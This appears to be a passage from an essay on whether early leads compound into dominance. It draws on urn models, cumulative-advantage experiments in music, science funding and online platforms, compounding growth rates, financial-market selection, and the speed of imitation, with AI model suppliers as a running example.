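In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers of large language models. They also identify economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later, and regard tipping towards one firm as a serious risk. These findings are compatible because, in Klemperer's account of competition for a market, firms compete hardest before customers are tied to any of them. Low prices now are therefore weak evidence that prices will stay low.

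Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of AI tasks halves about every six months. Vigorous competition could explain this, but so could falling costs, or companies accepting losses now in the hope of locking customers in. A clearer sign of lock-in would be a supplier that kept its customers after raising its prices or falling behind in quality.

Businesses that buy access to a model through software can often replace it without rebuilding everything around it, but they have to test the new one. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and a rival charges 20% less. If testing and adjustments cost $100,000, switching pays for itself in six months. But if the old supplier matches the price after three months, the company loses $50,000 by switching. Rapid competition can discourage switching because no advantage lasts long enough to repay the cost.

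A company that uses several suppliers at once pays more at the start, but no single supplier can then exploit it easily. If it has already tested three models, for example, it can send each task to whichever is best or cheapest that week. This works only while rivals' models are close enough in capability to substitute for one another.

Personal assistants could lock in users more strongly. Someone who switches would lose whatever the old assistant remembered from past conversations, and may also have to reconnect email, calendars and payment accounts and decide again what the assistant may do. Memory probably has diminishing returns, since a page about the user's job, family and preferences may replace much of what an assistant learned in a year. Switching would be much harder for a company whose staff have built hundreds of automated routines around one assistant.

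Lock-in depends largely on compatibility, as it did for Katz and Shapiro's networks. If users can export an assistant's memory in a form that rivals can read, and the same connections to email and other software work with every assistant, a better newcomer can compete for the leader's existing customers. Otherwise, it will have to rely mainly on people who have not yet chosen an assistant. The largest supplier has the most to lose from making its service compatible, so it is unlikely to do so without pressure from customers or regulators.

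## Do runaway winners owe their position to skill or to luck?

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, chance can decide which one takes the market. The sociologist Robert Merton described something similar among scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Nobel laureates told his colleague Harriet Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. When a famous researcher and an obscure one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, people tend to remember the famous name. One physicist was annoyed as a young man when celebrities got the credit for ideas he had also had, and later suspected he was getting credit for other people's.

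Merton named the Matthew effect after the gospel verse in which those who have much are given more and those who have little lose even that. Recognition brings better facilities for the next piece of work, so the effect can feed on itself. Recognition also depends on arbitrary limits. The French Academy had only 40 seats, and Merton said that Descartes, Pascal and Molière, who never got one, occupied the "41st chair".

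We can't tell from the laureates' stories how large the effect is. Healy (2014) explains in *Success breeds success up to a point* that runaway success could come from luck, bandwagons, or real quality that takes time to become apparent. A scientist who wins one prize after another may have been lucky early or may simply be better, and her list of prizes looks the same in both cases.

### Balls in an urn

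The simplest model of success breeding success is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is two in three. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. The chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves a one-in-three chance of drawing one of each. The possible mixes remain equally likely however long the game goes on, so when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of reds from 1 to 99 has the same chance.

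By then the share of red balls has almost stopped moving. If 70 of the 100 balls are red, one more draw makes the share either 70.3% or 69.3%. The share eventually settles, and someone who saw only the later draws might conclude that red had a natural advantage.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price adapted the urn to citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Pólya's version, drawing black, which represents failure, makes black more likely next time. Price thought this was wrong for scientific papers, because nothing happens when nobody cites one. In his version, only drawing red, which represents success, adds a ball. After n successes, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

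Suppose 1,000 people each start with an identical urn of this kind and stop at their first failure. About half fail immediately. About 100 have at least nine successes, ten have at least 99, and one has around 1,000. In Price's full model, new papers keep appearing and papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have. The model produces a similar curve, with a few papers cited very often and a great many hardly cited at all, and real citation counts look like this too. Luck could therefore produce the pattern, but so could differences in ability, as Shockley's hurdles showed.

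### Weak, proportional and strong feedback

Pólya's urn is a borderline case. To see why, let a and b be the number of customers (or citations, or balls) that two equally good contenders have, and let the chance that A gets the next one be:

a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ)

The exponent γ sets the strength of the feedback. At γ = 1 this is Pólya's urn.

| Leader's present share | Chance of getting the next customer, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
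|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 75% | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

When γ is below 1, being ahead helps, but not enough to maintain the lead. At γ = 0.5, for example, a leader with 90% of the customers gets only 75% of the new ones, so its share falls, and in the long run the two contenders split the market evenly. When γ is 1, the leader's share stays the same on average, and chance determines where it settles. When γ is above 1, the leader gets a larger share of new customers than it already holds, and one contender eventually takes nearly the whole market. In the equation for a lead, a is negative in the first case, zero in the second and positive in the third.

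Strong feedback can decide the contest quickly. With γ = 2 and one ball of each colour at the start, there is a 54% chance that every later draw matches the first.

### When one contender is better

In 2001 the physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási added quality to a model of this kind for networks such as the web, where a page attracts new links partly because it already has many. They gave each page a quality score, called fitness, and made its chance of getting the next link proportional to its fitness multiplied by the number of links it already has. In this model a newcomer with high fitness can overtake an established page, as Google did among search engines.

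With proportional feedback and a constant difference in fitness, the fitter of two contenders always wins eventually, but this may take a long time. If A is 10% fitter than B, A's size relative to B's grows only as the eleventh root of A's own growth. To double its relative size, A has to become about 2,000 times as large. If B has a head start, it is much harder for A to overtake it.

| A's advantage in fitness | Growth A needs to catch a rival ten times its size |
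|---|---|
| 10% | 100 billion-fold |
| 50% | 1,000-fold |
| 100% | 100-fold |

No market on Earth is large enough for the first of these. Anyone relying on quality to win in the long run therefore needs either a large advantage or a contest that is still in its early stages. When feedback is stronger than proportional, the worse contender can win permanently, so even unlimited time may not help.

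### Eight versions of the same music market

History usually happens only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have been a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this by running the same market several times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

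The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than in that independent group. The same song could also do much better in one world than in another. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

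In a second experiment, Salganik and colleagues listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them in a grid. The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. Part of this change may have come from people starting at the top of the list rather than trusting other listeners, though real charts and search results also steer people to the top. The relation between quality and success also became more convex, meaning that a small gain in quality brought a larger gain in success among the best songs. This matters for Rosen's account of superstars, because some of what looks like a reward for being slightly better came from people following each other.

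Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from a second pool of participants with different backgrounds and tastes. Another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking and showed the false counts to new listeners. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. High quality seems to have kept songs from failing more reliably than it made them the most popular.

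The participants had no stake in the outcome, and each chose only once. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews. On the other hand, someone buying a machine tool has much more reason to find out which one works than someone downloading a free song.

### Giving people success at random

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested this in four experiments on real websites, giving some people an early success and leaving others alone. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), an announcement from University College London, describes the experiments.

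| Website | What the researchers gave | Later success with the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A first donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | An endorsement of a review | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award to a very active editor | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | A dozen signatures | 66% | 52% |

On Kickstarter, for example, success meant at least one further donation, and on Change.org it meant at least one further signature. Since the researchers chose the recipients at random, recipients and non-recipients should have been equally deserving on average, so the difference in their later success is strong evidence that success causes more success.

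The researchers also varied the size of the gifts. Doubling a gift did not double later success, and larger gifts generally added little. The feedback therefore looks weaker than proportional, and feedback of that kind evens out shares instead of producing a monopoly. A first donation may help mainly by reassuring people that a project isn't hopeless, and a second donation can't repeat that effect.

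The petition result was the least certain of the four, because the gift had no significant effect on the signing rate. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that experiment with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of gifts. This time, more free signatures led to more real ones, but the effect was small. They concluded that the number of signatures a petition already has may play only a minor role in whether it succeeds.

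### Just above and just below the line

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that awards grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a cut-off gets the money. An applicant just above the cut-off is probably no better than one just below, so comparing the two groups comes close to studying grants awarded by lottery.

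Researchers who narrowly won the first grant were more likely than those who narrowly lost to win a mid-career grant later (26% against 10%) and to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). The gap in later funding, excluding the first grant, was €40,000 after four years and about €180,000 after eight. But narrow winners did not publish more or get more citations than narrow losers, so the first grant had not made them measurably better scientists.

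Much of the gap came from narrow losers giving up. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won. The rest of the gap arose because winners who applied succeeded more often. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier grant, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

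A much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect in about 110,000 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those with early funding won later funding, against 15% of those without. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a statistical model of all the applications, early funding still appeared to have a real effect, by making applicants more likely to apply again. It did not raise reviewers' scores. The study counted only later applications to the same funder, so it may have missed unsuccessful applicants who later won funding elsewhere. Even so, the Dutch effect now looks unusually large.

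Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, came closest to testing Merton's original claim, that the same work gets more recognition if its author is famous. They studied biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, had appointed as investigators. The appointment is a great honour, but it also brings money that might improve later research, so they counted new citations to papers the biologists had published before it. They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Both papers in each pair had come out in the same journal and year and had almost the same number of citations up to the appointment.

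After the appointment, the new investigators' papers were cited only slightly more than matched papers. Papers already at least three years old gained nothing on average. Those from the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, against an average total of 68 for matched papers. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The gain was larger for papers in lesser journals, papers on new topics, and papers by less eminent investigators. These results make sense if readers rely on reputation when they can't easily judge the work.

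Azoulay and colleagues also used a method closer to the usual one, comparing similar scientists rather than similar papers, and the honour appeared to matter much more. Requiring the papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that apparent effect. Other studies that control only for the scientist's quality have probably attributed to fame some of the effect of better papers.

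### The best record may not belong to the best player

If luck in one contest carries over to the next, a perfect record can be worse evidence of ability than a very good one. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in 2012 with a model in which contestants differ both in skill and in how strongly one result affects the next.

Suppose 2,000 people each play ten rounds. Half are able, with a 60% chance of success, and half are less able, with a 40% chance. Half of each group work in a steady trade, where each round is a separate test. The others work in a snowballing trade, where the first result decides all ten.

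| Successes in ten rounds | Able people | Less able people | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| 9 | 20 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 303 | 200 | 60% |

Almost everyone with a perfect record comes from the snowballing trade and has passed only one real test. An employer who wants able people but doesn't know which trade each candidate comes from should hire someone with nine successes rather than ten. If she knows that all the candidates work in the steady trade, she should hire the one with ten.

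Risk-taking has a similar effect. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which the top performer among many firms is probably the one whose results vary most. If 100 careful firms average 105 points with a standard deviation of 5, and 100 reckless firms average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the best careful firm will score about 118 and the best reckless one about 138. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found that the average skill of survivors can fall after many rounds of elimination, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

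These results depend on contestants differing in something besides skill, and they don't imply that top performers are usually mediocre. In chess, where a world champion has played thousands of games under the same rules, the best record almost certainly belongs to one of the best players.

### A simulation of talent and luck

*Talent versus Luck*, a 2018 simulation study by Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda, concluded that the most successful people are almost never the most talented. Its 1,000 simulated people each start with 10 units of capital. Their talent averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 40 simulated years they run into lucky and unlucky events. An unlucky event halves a person's capital. A lucky one doubles it, but only if the person exploits it, which happens with a probability equal to their talent. In one run, the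 richest person had a talent of 0.61 and ended with 2,560 units, while the most talented, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit.

The assumptions largely determine this result. Take someone of average talent who meets ten events, each as likely to be lucky as unlucky. An extra 0.1 of talent gives her half a doubling on average, which multiplies her capital by 1.4, while chance typically multiplies or divides it by almost seven. Talent also gives no protection against bad luck in this simulation, though in reality prudent people can limit their losses, for example by insuring their houses. If talent gave people the same chance of escaping an unlucky event as of exploiting a lucky one, the extra 0.1 would double her capital, and chance would typically multiply or divide it by between four and five.

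The number of events matters more. Talent's contribution grows in proportion to the number of events, while the typical effect of chance grows only with its square root. With 1,000 events instead of ten, the extra 0.1 of talent in the original set-up would be worth 50 doublings and luck about 28. (Doubling that often is unrealistic, but the comparison comes out the same if each event changes a person's fortune by a fraction of a percent.) The simulation is therefore a reasonable model of a career with a few big breaks, such as founding two or three companies, but a poor model of a career made up of many events, such as a surgeon's or a market-maker's.

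As with the Swedish earners, we can't tell how much talent helps from the talent of the people at the top. About two-thirds of the simulated people have talent between 0.5 and 0.7, and only about 2% are above 0.8, so the luckiest person will probably have middling talent.

### What a monopoly reveals about skill

Suppose two companies start with one customer each and the feedback is strong, with γ = 2. One of them will end up with practically the whole market whether they are equally good, 10% apart or far apart. A monopoly therefore tells us nothing about the size of the gap in skill, and is only weak evidence about which company is better. If one company's quality raises its odds of attracting each customer by 10% over what its popularity alone would give, it wins the market about 55% of the time. If its quality doubles those odds, it wins about 80% of the time.

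A 10% advantage raises a company's chance of dominating such a market from 50% to 55%, which still leaves a 45% chance of getting almost nothing. But if the company competed in 101 separate markets, each starting afresh, it would win most of them about 84% of the time. Repeated wins in unrelated markets are therefore much better evidence of skill than an overwhelming share of one market. Real companies seldom start afresh, though, because the winner of one market can spend its profits on the next.

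## When does reinvestment widen a lead?

A company reinvests when it spends the profits from one market on winning the next, and this can turn a small edge into a lasting difference in growth. Suppose two firms start with the same amount of capital. One earns 10% a year on it, and the other, which has slightly better managers, earns 10.5%. If both reinvest all their profits, the better firm will have twice as much capital as the other after about 150 years. If everything in both firms happened 100 times as fast, reaching that gap would take about 18 months.

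### How growth rates change shares

Let s be a contender's share of some total, s₀ its share at the start, and d the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. After t years:

s/(1 − s) = [s₀/(1 − s₀)] × e^(dt)

A contender with 1% of the total has one unit for every 99 that the others have, so it must grow 99-fold relative to them to reach half. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6/d years, where d is the difference in annual growth rates, written as a decimal. If the contender grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, it takes about 230 years, and at 20 points it takes about 23. At 2 points, the contender has only about 7% after a century, and going from half to 99% takes another 230 years.

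The log gap rises by the same d every year, so this lead isn't self-reinforcing. The leader's share still approaches 100% if the difference in growth rates lasts.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied the same reasoning to species that compete for one niche. In his example, recounted in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018), one species doubles once per period and another doubles 1.01 times. If they start with equal numbers, the faster species is twice as numerous after 100 periods and about 1,000 times as numerous after 1,000. The paper points out that this result depends on growth staying exponential, and that otherwise the two species may coexist.

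Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, found that abnormally fast growth rarely lasts and that countries tend to fall back towards the average growth rate. A country with 1% of world output that grew 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest would produce half of world output after 92 years. If its advantage halved every ten years instead, its share would never rise much above 2%.

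### A head start on the same growth curve

Now suppose that two contenders are equally good and follow exactly the same path, but one of them started a year earlier. Whether the early start matters more over time depends on how growth changes with size. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, use a simple law for this:

dx/dt = k × x^p

Here x is the contender's size, k is its efficiency, and p sets how strongly its growth depends on its size. If p is 0, the contender adds the same amount each year however large it is, so its percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, it grows by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If p is 2, its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

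With p = 2 and k = 1, the solution is x = 1/(T − t), where T is the time at which x becomes infinite. If T is 10 for the leader and 11 for the follower, the leader starts 10% ahead. The table compares their ratio with the ratios under the other two laws, starting from the same lead.

| Time in years | Leader's multiple of the follower's size, p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
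| 5 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 11 |

In every column the follower stays exactly one year behind, but the ratio falls towards 1, stays the same or explodes. (Nothing real becomes infinite, so the p = 2 law has to fail before year 10. The question is how large the ratio gets before it does.)

If the contenders also differ in efficiency, both survive when p is below 1. The long-run ratio of their sizes is the ratio of their efficiencies raised to the power 1/(1 − p). A 10% advantage in efficiency therefore produces a 10% lead in size at p = 0, a 21% lead at p = 0.5 and a 2.6-fold lead at p = 0.9. At p = 1 the more efficient contender always wins in the end, as the fitter one did under proportional feedback. At p = 2 the contender with the larger product of efficiency and starting size wins, so one that is 10% more efficient but starts 20% smaller will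 lose. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) describes the three outcomes as survival of everyone, of the fittest and of the first.

These laws came from chemistry and biology. In 1986 chemists made a short piece of DNA that helped assemble copies of itself, but many copies stuck together and stopped working, which gave p = 0.5. In 1938 the mathematician Vito Volterra reasoned that the growth of a sexually reproducing population depends on males and females meeting, which implies p = 2 if we ignore the difference between the sexes.

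Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry propose that central banks make interest proportional to the sum held raised to a power, p, slightly below 1. At 5% a year, continuous compounding multiplies any sum by 148 over a century. With p = 0.95, one euro would grow 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. The rich would stay rich, but the ratio between large and small fortunes would shrink.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, as rising output led to more workers, capital and technology. In the most advanced economies, however, output per person has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Given that steady growth, we shouldn't expect one rich country to pull away from another merely because it is larger.

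It is also unclear whose size should count. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a world in which growth speeds up with size, as it might after AI automates most work. A country with a quarter of world output would then outgrow every smaller country if each grew alone. But if the others traded with one another, they would form a single economy three times its size and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest this way.

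### Do accurate forecasters end up with all the money?

A trader's only advantage in a financial market may be a more accurate belief, so financial markets are a good place to study how a purely cognitive edge compounds. Economists have long argued that markets move money from people with poor judgement to people with better judgement. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Armen Alchian, who in 1950 compared economic competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

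Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and some of them have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. The result requires complete markets, meaning that people can bet on or against every outcome that affects them, and total wealth that stays within fixed bounds. Under those conditions, patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk.

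Suppose Anna and Ben bet repeatedly on unrelated events, each with a 60% chance of happening. Anna believes the chance is 60%, and Ben believes it is 55%. Each reinvests everything and divides the money according to their beliefs, which is how a trader maximises expected long-run growth. Anna puts 60% of her wealth on the event and 40% against it, and Ben puts 55% and 45%.

They pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare their wealth. If the event happens, the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's is multiplied by 0.60/0.55, or 1.09. If it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

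0.6 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005

A tenfold lead is a log gap of 2.3, so Anna needs about 450 bets to build one from an equal start. Because of luck, Ben still has about a one-in-seven chance of being ahead after 450 bets, but only about a 1% chance after 2,000. The speed at which Anna's lead grows also depends on the square of Ben's error. If he halved his error by believing the chance was 57.5%, Anna would need about 1,800 bets to build a tenfold lead, four times as many.

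How fast this happens depends on how often people bet. At one bet a minute, Anna would get her tenfold lead within a day, but at one a year it would take longer than any firm is likely to last. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calibrated a model of this kind to a whole economy and found the process "excessively slow".

Anna becomes dominant by winning Ben's money rather than by producing more. If each starts with $100, she can never have more than $200. As her share grows, market prices move towards her 60% estimate, because a price in this model is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. The prices become more accurate, which may be useful to other people.

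Ben could also learn from experience. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compared traders who learn at different speeds. They found that if one trader knows the odds from the start and another has to estimate them from results, the second trader's forecasts become almost perfect, but its share of wealth still falls towards zero. In the simplest case, with one unknown probability, multiplying the number of bets by 100 makes the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's about ten times as large.

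However, a trader who learns fast can lose everything to a slower one by ruling out the truth. If the true probability is 60% and Ben considers only 55% and 65%, no amount of evidence will lead him to the right answer. A slower learner who considers every possibility will eventually take his money. Easley and colleagues found that even tiny errors in the set of possibilities, or small random mistakes in updating, ruin a trader in the long run. An advantage in thinking that depends on a precise model of the world can therefore easily be lost if the world changes.

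### How a less accurate trader can win

Patience, as well as accuracy, helps a trader gain wealth relative to others. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) combines the two in a survival index, the logarithm of a trader's patience minus a measure of the error in her beliefs. In the example, Ben's five-point error about the odds lowers his index by 0.005 per bet. He can make up for it by keeping about 0.5% more of his wealth than Anna does after each bet. If Anna keeps 95%, Ben keeps 96% and both spend the rest, the ratio of their wealth moves in Ben's favour about as fast as it previously moved in Anna's.

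The result can also fail if traders can't bet on every outcome. Blume and Easley give an example with one asset and two buyers. One buyer correctly believes that the asset will double her money, and the other believes that it will triple his. He saves more because he expects a higher return, and she can't bet against his forecast. She starts with half of their combined wealth but has 16% of it at the fifth date and less than 3% at the tenth. If there were a market where she could bet against him, he would lose everything instead.

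Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the problem is more general. The economist Coury and a co-author found that, however patient the traders are, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, including some that never approach the truth. Real markets are incomplete. A person can't, for example, sell shares in a rival's future salary or easily bet against a private company.

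The result also fails when the whole economy grows, because attitudes to risk then affect how much people save. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, slight differences in preferences are enough for an investor to dominate even if their beliefs stay far from the truth.

A trader with accurate beliefs can still ruin herself by betting too much. Suppose Anna correctly believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and she stakes all her money on it at even odds, ten times in a row. On average, she ends with more than six times her starting wealth, but only because of the 0.6% chance that she wins all ten bets. Otherwise, she ends with nothing.

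### Why compounding stops

The Medallion fund, which the mathematician Jim Simons built at his firm Renaissance Technologies, may be the closest real example of Anna. Simons hired scientists and code breakers instead of Wall Street veterans and used their algorithms to predict short-term price changes. *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024) reports that the fund returned an average of almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023, more than four times the return of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Competitors tried to build similar algorithms but failed to match the fund.

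A $10 billion fund that compounded at 39% a year would pass $7 trillion in 20 years. Simons kept Medallion far smaller because he believed its methods would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. The fund paid out its profits every year to stay at around $10 billion. Renaissance also ran funds for the public, which had double-digit losses in 2020 while Medallion gained 76%. So Renaissance couldn't extend its best results to all the money it managed.

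Trading has rising costs because large trades move prices against the trader. Suppose a fund can earn 40% on its first $10 billion but only 10%, the ordinary return, on anything above that. At $100 billion it earns 13% overall, and its advantage over an ordinary investor has fallen from 30 percentage points to three. Market saturation has a similar effect. The leader runs out of new customers first and stops growing, and an equally good follower then catches up.

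Medallion's owners spent or gave away much of what they couldn't usefully reinvest. Simons pledged most of his fortune to charity, and he and his wife gave more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and committees after 2015. His colleague Robert Mercer became a major Republican donor. The fund's profits bought some political influence, though it was partly on opposite sides. Simons was worth an estimated $31.8 billion when he died, which made him the 49th-richest person in the world.

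Owners may prefer spending profits to reinvesting them for growth. In the example of the two firms, the better one falls behind if it pays out more than about 5% of its profits and the other pays out nothing. According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that serves its owners well by maximising the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail in the end, because it keeps too little money to survive a run of losses.

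Taxes reduce the amount left to reinvest. According to The Irish Times' *Executives at hedge fund Renaissance to pay $7bn in back taxes* (2021), a Senate panel accused Renaissance of using bank-made options to pay a 20% tax rate on its profits rather than 39%. An investor who earns 40% a year before tax and reinvests everything left after tax would multiply her money 258 times in 20 years at the lower rate, but only 79 times at the higher one. The panel's head said the options also bypassed limits on bank lending for stock speculation. Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* put the eventual settlement at up to $7 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties.

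A tax at the same rate for everyone slows the growth of a lead but doesn't reverse it. If one investor earns 40% and another 10%, a 39% tax cuts the difference in their growth rates from 30 percentage points to about 18. To close the gap, a tax or regulation has to fall harder on whoever is ahead. Examples include a tax rate that rises with wealth and a rule that stops the largest company from buying its rivals.

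## How fast do rivals catch up?

Copying always works against the leader, because followers can learn from the leader, who has nobody ahead to learn from. The fourth premise of the snowball argument, that a lead grows faster than rivals copy it, therefore depends on how long copying takes. Medallion's competitors never matched its algorithms, but economists who have studied many inventions find that industrial secrets rarely last. They also find that making a copy usually takes much longer than learning how the original works.

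### How knowledge gets out

Engineers can copy a rival's product by taking it apart. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and the designer Andrei Tupolev had his staff dismantle one and reproduce it. The copy flew in May 1947, less than five years after the original's first flight. A follower with money can also buy the product. Japan went to war against Russia in 1904 with six battleships, all ordered from British yards.

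Knowledge also travels with people. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 although Britain forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. There he rebuilt the spinning machinery largely from memory. Some inventors publish what they know. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that any competitor could read.

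Espionage can also help a follower catch up, though mostly when the follower is already competent. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared East German informants' reports from 1970 to 1989 with productivity in each industry. Industries that received more stolen information closed more of the gap with West Germany, and the benefit was greatest where East Germany had started close behind.

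Secrecy can't stop rivals from having the same idea. Frank Whittle in England and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran experimental jet engines in 1937, and neither knew about the other's work.

### What imitation costs

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms and reported in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They usually knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Information about processes leaked more slowly, since a competitor can buy a product but can't easily get inside the factory.

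Even after rivals learn about a new product, they need time and money to copy it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention, usually because the inventor had know-how that the imitator lacked. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only about 11%, and rivals copied about 60% of the patented products within four years.

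Suppose a company takes four years to develop a product, and a rival learns how it works a year after the launch. If the rival needs 70% as long, its copy appears 3.8 years after the original. If the leader brings out a new generation every two years, the rival will always be almost two generations behind, even though no secret lasts more than a year. What matters for a lead is how long copying takes compared with the time between one advance and the next. (Mansfield's figures come from managers' answers about American manufacturing decades ago, so they are a starting point for other fields rather than a law.)

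### Having a technology and using it

Most countries get new technologies far later than that. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies across 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships and less than 20 years for personal computers. But many of these countries were too poor to compete with the inventor, so the average doesn't predict how soon a serious rival will catch up.

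In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri separated when a technology arrives in a country from how widely people there use it. They found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries had shrunk in arrival dates but grown in use.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on the same distinction. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, take decades to raise productivity. The country that spreads them furthest gains the most, even if another country invented them. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy, largely by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries.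 In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms then put computers to use more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding thinks a large supply of ordinary engineers mattered more in these cases than a few brilliant ones.

If a new technology doubles the productivity of every firm that adopts it, and a tenth of the leader's economy adopts it, the leader's output rises by about 10%. If half of a follower's economy adopts an older version that raises productivity by only 60%, the follower's output rises by 30%.

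Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and it concerns economic leadership over decades. It applies less well to technology a government can use from one building, such as a code-breaking machine. People also disagree about which country is better at spreading AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes China as the country more concerned with practical uses and with getting AI into its economy. But in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), Ding found that China ranked on average about 14th on measures of innovation and only about 47th on diffusion. His data are from 2020, before companies had today's AI to adopt.

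### Weapons that spread and weapons that don't

Military rivals have the strongest reasons to copy each other, yet some innovations spread in a few years and others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz attributes the difference to how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change is hardest for old organisations that have a fixed idea of their task and rarely experiment.

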